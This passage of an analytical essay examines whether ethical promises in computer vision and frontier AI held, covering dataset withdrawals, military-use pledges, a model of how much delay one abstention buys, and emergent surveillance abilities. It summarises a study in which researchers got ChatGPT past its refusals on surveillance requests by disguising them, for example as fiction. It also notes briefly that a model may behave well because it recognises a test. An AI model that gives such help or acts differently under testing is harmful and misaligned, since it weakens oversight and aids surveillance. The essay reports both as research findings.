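The first figure depends on the date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For anything a developer withholds, the delay before outsiders catch up may therefore be longer when counted from the day the developer first had the capability.

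In October, the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the leading closed models of March or April, roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests that defenders had a head start of months, not years, though it does not prove that the open-weight model matched Mythos Preview.

They made good use of the time, though it was probably too short. Anthropic wrote in June that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, and that checking, reporting and fixing them now took longer. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical flaws as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were strained, took this as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in discovered flaws to continue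 for a long time.

Replacing cryptography may take longer still. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they had previously expected the move to take several years. Both companies know the weaknesses and have plenty of engineers. A hospital or a small bank has neither advantage, and will probably still be using the old methods when other developers' models can find the same weaknesses.

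## What the cases share and where they differ

The ten promises and norms below come from researchers, publishers, conferences and companies. Some rows cover several parties that promised much the same thing and then behaved differently.

| Promise or norm | Who could check it | Cost of keeping it | Who could substitute | Gatekeeper or law | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Duke and Stanford: stop distributing images of people | Anyone who read later papers | Little, after years of distribution | People with copies | None at first, conferences later | Held at Duke and Stanford, eroded in the field |
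| Journals: research on people needs consent and ethics approval | Editors, from documents | Retractions and some embarrassment | Other journals, preprint sites | Publishers | Held at Springer Nature, uneven at Wiley |
| NeurIPS: authors discuss possible harm | Anyone in 2020, less easily since | Usually under two hours | Other conferences | The conference | Eroded |
| CVPR: authors avoid withdrawn datasets | Reviewers who recognise the names | Comparisons with older methods | Other conferences | The conference | Stricter on paper, compliance unknown |
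| Joseph Redmon: stop developing YOLO | Anyone | Work he loved and a leading role | Several other teams | None | Held |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft: limit face recognition sales | Mostly the companies | Actual or possible police sales | Clearview, NEC and others | No national law | Held at Microsoft, eroded at IBM and Amazon |
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Google | Large contracts | Microsoft, Amazon and others | None | Abandoned |
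| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Pentagon business, with billions at risk | OpenAI, Google and others | None, and the government opposed it | Held |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: stop or hold back if safeguards fall behind | Mostly the companies | Delay while rivals advance | Other developers | No law requires a pause | Abandoned at Anthropic, eroded at OpenAI |
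| Anthropic: Mythos models only for approved customers | Anthropic and its customers | Part of the market | Rivals, within months | Government controls for part of June | Held so far |

Ten cases are enough to refute a general rule but not to establish one, especially since Anthropic appears in three of them.

### Four explanations

Rules about procedure seem to outlast limits on the purpose of research or software. Springer Nature retracts papers that lack ethics approval, whereas Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Ethics approval is also easier to check, because an editor can look at the date on the approval letter, while Google never said which surveillance violates "internationally accepted norms".

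Several cases don't fit this explanation. The compulsory impact section at NeurIPS was purely procedural and lasted one year. Anthropic's promise to pause was also procedural. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as a binary trigger, which is a very clear kind of rule, but Anthropic still dropped it. Microsoft's limit on police sales and Anthropic's limits on military use both restrict purposes, and both have held.

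Like the consent rule, those two limits are precise enough that an exception would be hard to explain away. A company would find it difficult to break such a promise quietly but could still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Enforcement explains more. Ring planned to launch its face recognition feature everywhere except the places with strict biometric laws. NeurIPS authors answered fewer than a third of the ethics reviews they received in 2021, but every author whose acceptance depended on changes made them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains why appeals do worse than enforcement. A laboratory that adopts a burdensome standard alone gains nothing from it if its rivals don't follow. Navaie proposes spreading the burden to everyone. Conferences could require the standard for acceptance, regulators could write it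 into purchasing rules, and funders could spend 5 to 10% of their safety budgets on outside attempts to refute important results. Navaie writes about standards of evidence in safety research and has not yet tried the scheme with a conference or funder, but the reasoning applies to any restraint that puts those who practise it at a disadvantage.

A powerful customer can also penalise restraint. The appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's argument that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic kept its limits anyway. Redmon and Microsoft also kept theirs though nobody enforced them, so a norm can last without enforcement. A rule may accomplish little if its enforcers are weak. Clearview has resisted paying its European fines, and CVPR relies on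 reviewers to notice that a dataset has been withdrawn.

Withdrawal failed to remove all the material in every case where other people already had copies, but there were few such cases. Microsoft could not take back photographs that other people had downloaded. The original Duke video did disappear, as far as the Princeton researchers could tell, but the more popular cropped version survived. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable in an evening because its customers had never had the weights.

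One refusal achieves less when more people can do the same work. Redmon released his last version of YOLO in April 2018, and other teams have since released eleven more. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months. Redmon and Anthropic both kept their word, but the availability of substitutes limited what their refusals achieved.

Substitutes can still give a company a reason to abandon a promise. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Microsoft cited the same danger in 2020 and kept its limit, and Google left Project Maven while Microsoft and Amazon were taking part. All three companies faced competition, so competition alone can't explain why only Anthropic abandoned its promise.

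### How much delay one abstention buys

Even when others can do the work, they need time. A simple model illustrates how that time depends on how many of them there are. Its inputs don't come from any real technology.

Suppose that N groups work independently towards the same result, and that each reaches it at a constant average rate of r times a year. Together they succeed at a rate of Nr, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(Nr) years. If one group abstains, the expected wait becomes 1/((N − 1)r). The abstention therefore adds

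1/((N − 1)r) − 1/(Nr) = 1/(N(N − 1)r) years.

With r = 0.5, a group working alone would need two years on average, and one abstention has these effects:

| Groups at work | Expected wait | Expected wait if one abstains | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 days | 81 days | 8 days |
| 3 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |

In this model, one group's refusal delays a technology 15 times as long in a field of three groups as in a field of ten. In the larger field, six groups would have to abstain to delay it by about three and a half months. Refusals only postpone the technology unless every group refuses.

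The model treats all groups as equal, but they seldom are. Suppose that one of three groups has a rate of 1 and the other two have rates of 0.25, which keeps the total the same as before. The delay is then 16 months instead of four if the leader abstains, and less than two months if one of the slower groups does.

The formula also leaves out how other groups react when one leaves the field. They may speed up, because its customers and staff become available to them, or they may follow its example. OpenAI did a little of both after Anthropic's refusal. It took the Pentagon contract but then agreed to an explicit limit on surveillance with purchased data. Real groups are also not independent, since they read each other's papers, and their chances of success usually rise as work accumulates.

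The model's most serious omission is the difference between winners, which is Anthropic's main worry about pausing alone. If the most careful of three groups abstains, the public gains four months, but a less careful group then produces the result.

### Where frontier AI differs

Restraint looks more promising in frontier AI than in computer vision because frontier AI has fewer competitors. Anyone with one ordinary graphics card could train the fourth version of YOLO. Training a leading language model takes far more computing power than a small team can afford, and by 2025 METR had found only twelve developers with published safety frameworks. One developer's decision to hold back should therefore matter more than Redmon's did.

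Frontier developers can also control access for longer than dataset publishers can. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* recounts how OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China in February 2025, after their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. Duke could not withdraw its footage from the military academies that had downloaded it.

But frontier developers have much more money at stake. Redmon gave up a research project, while Anthropic now answers to public shareholders. Governments also take a closer interest in frontier AI. No government is known to have threatened a vision researcher for refusing military work, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Because frontier AI has few developers, each refusal matters more, but a government also has fewer companies to pressure. Government pressure can also favour restraint, as it did when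 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

The harms also differ. Surveillance is familiar, and most disputes about it concern whether a particular use is justified. A New York detective and a civil liberties lawyer may agree on what a face search did and still disagree about whether the police should have run it. Almost everyone agrees that the worst harms people fear from frontier models, such as losing control of an AI system, would be terrible, but they disagree about whether those harms will happen.

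Navaie explains why evidence doesn't easily settle this. Safety researchers have to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and they can't test a system until it fails if failure would be catastrophic. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most research, but safety researchers need to know about the remaining 0.1%.

Agreement about how bad an outcome would be should make it easier for developers to promise to avoid it, but uncertainty about the outcome makes it harder to say when the promise applies. Adam Harvey could name the companies that had used the Duke footage, whereas a critic who thinks a developer should pause has to argue from test results that the developer produced and interprets. Some frontier harms are less speculative, including breaking into computer systems and profiling people from purchased records. Computer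 vision's record is a better guide to these harms than to a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Who gains from publication

Publishing a discovery can help people prevent harm as well as cause it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". How much it helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to spread.

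Disclosing software flaws is usually the better choice, at least after the maker has had a warning, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often more like the lock case because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that, for a significant fraction of AI research, publication would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

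Research on tracking people does badly by this test if a police force that follows a dissident counts as the attacker, because the dissident can't replace her face or build, and a published tracking method gives her little protection. Counting the police as the attacker is a political judgement, and many police forces would reject it. Redmon's free code and trained weights also enlarged the Goldilocks zone, because they let people run a good detector without knowing how to build one.

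The flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview are mostly the kind that makers can fix, so the framework supports telling the makers first. The weaknesses in cryptography are more like the lock's, because replacements exist but will take years to install everywhere. Shevlane and Dafoe's account of software needs an update, because they assumed that programmers could keep up with the flaws people found. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that checking and fixing flaws took longer than finding them.

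A further difficulty is that others can replicate and publish a model its developer has withheld, as happened during OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all possible attackers, not only the most capable. This is a good reason to withhold a model that states could rebuild but ordinary criminals could not. It no longer applies once anyone publishes a replica, because criminals can then use the replica with no more skill than the original would have required.

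Shevlane and Dafoe also think that researchers should set aside the argument that somebody else will publish soon and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the model of delay, that means comparing a field in which all ten groups continue with one in which all ten stop. A conference writing a rule for all its authors should make this comparison. A single team can't stop the other nine, so if it cares only about the outcome, it has to weigh its sacrifice against a delay of eight days. A researcher could therefore reasonably vote for a ban and still doubt the value of observing it alone.

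### Surveillance skills that nobody ordered

Two recent studies connect computer vision with frontier AI because each involves a system that could help with surveillance, though nobody had built it for that purpose.

In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) examined software that searches video for a particular object, such as one stolen car. They prepared two training sets of about 93,000 pictures each, one with 1,792 people in it and one with none. They then tested how well models trained on each set could find every picture of a given person. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the correct pictures come near the top of the results.

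| Model and test | Trained with people | Trained without people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, YouTube clips | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| CLIP trained from scratch, YouTube clips | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, Market-1501 (supermarket cameras) | 26.3 | 23.5 |

CLIP, a widely used image model, had already been trained on pictures from the web, many of which show people. The first row is therefore weak evidence that the skill came from objects alone. The second row is stronger evidence, because that version was trained from scratch and removing people from the data still made almost no difference.

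The supermarket scores are much lower, and far below those of purpose-built methods. Real security cameras often produce poor images like these, so the unintended skill probably doesn't yet come close to matching dedicated tracking software. But a police force might choose an object-search model because its training data contained no people, wrongly assuming that it couldn't follow anyone.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two safeguards. A filter excluded anything it recognised as a person from the searchable database, and extra training taught the model to treat pictures of the same person as dissimilar. Together they cut the score on the YouTube clips from 86.8 to 1.7, while the score for other objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0. The extra training required pictures of people, so the developers would have to collect the data they had meant to avoid.

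The safeguards also have gaps. The filter can miss people, and it may miss some groups more often than others. With the extra training alone, the score on another surveillance benchmark rose from 0.6 for whole figures to 6.1 when the researchers searched with a cropped part of the body. Anyone who runs the software on their own computers could presumably leave the filter out.

Language models can also help by explaining how to build a surveillance system. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, two researchers at Simon Fraser University tested 110 requests on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in and using a new session each time. Half of the requests were in plain language, such as one for a system to recognise faces from 500 cameras at once. The other half used tricks to get round refusals, such as presenting the request as fiction.

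ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 73 of 110 overall. When the researchers added a standard trick to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Of the 40 disguised requests it helped with, 35 got answers that neither raised a legal or ethical concern nor suggested a less intrusive method.

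These figures don't show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general. The researchers developed their prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, and one person judged all the answers. Ratings from two AI judges matched that person's between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the judge and its instructions. The website didn't show which version of the model produced the answers. Some requests could have come from a legitimate security contractor, so a helpful answer was not always a mistake.

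The researchers also did not compare the answers with what a web search would have found. They accept that much of the information is available elsewhere, but argue that ChatGPT combines it and adapts it to the user's situation. This would mainly help people with modest skills or states with little technical capacity. Both fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

In both studies, the ability to help with surveillance came from a more general skill. The search models had learned to tell similar objects apart, and ChatGPT had learned to write code and plan technical systems. Declining to build surveillance products, as Google promised in 2018, would not have prevented either result. A developer that wants to limit such abilities has to test for them and then control how people use the system, which is easier with a hosted model than with published code.

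### Do famous cases exaggerate failure?

The record could make restraint look weaker than it is, because journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than one a company quietly keeps. For example, a researcher who turned down a police grant in 2019 and told nobody would not appear among the ten cases.

Some failures are hard to see because they involve no broken promise. In *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), three graduate students at American universities describe reading Kalluri and colleagues' study of surveillance patents soon after starting their degrees. They were working to advance AI, and they worried that their research might serve oppression. More established researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person". Nobody had made a promise to break, but the conversations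 did not help the students decide what to refuse.

All three now do critical research on AI with other disciplines, a change of direction that a list of public refusals would not include. They chose to write about experiences that had troubled them, and three people are too few to show how common such experiences are. Still, their account suggests that unrecorded cases could make the field look either better or worse.

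Examining a complete set of promises is a better check than adding more anecdotes. Wang and colleagues scored every company that signed the 2023 White House commitments, whether or not anyone had accused it of breaking them. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

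The companies that feature most in disputes about frontier AI thus did better than the other signatories, which is some evidence that the famous cases are not unusually bad. But large AI developers also publish more about their models, and Wang and colleagues had to rely on public documents because the White House had set up no system for checking compliance.

Computer vision has no equivalent survey of every promise. The closest substitutes are the Princeton study of papers that used withdrawn datasets and the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. Both covered mostly papers that had never caused a scandal, and both found frequent lapses.
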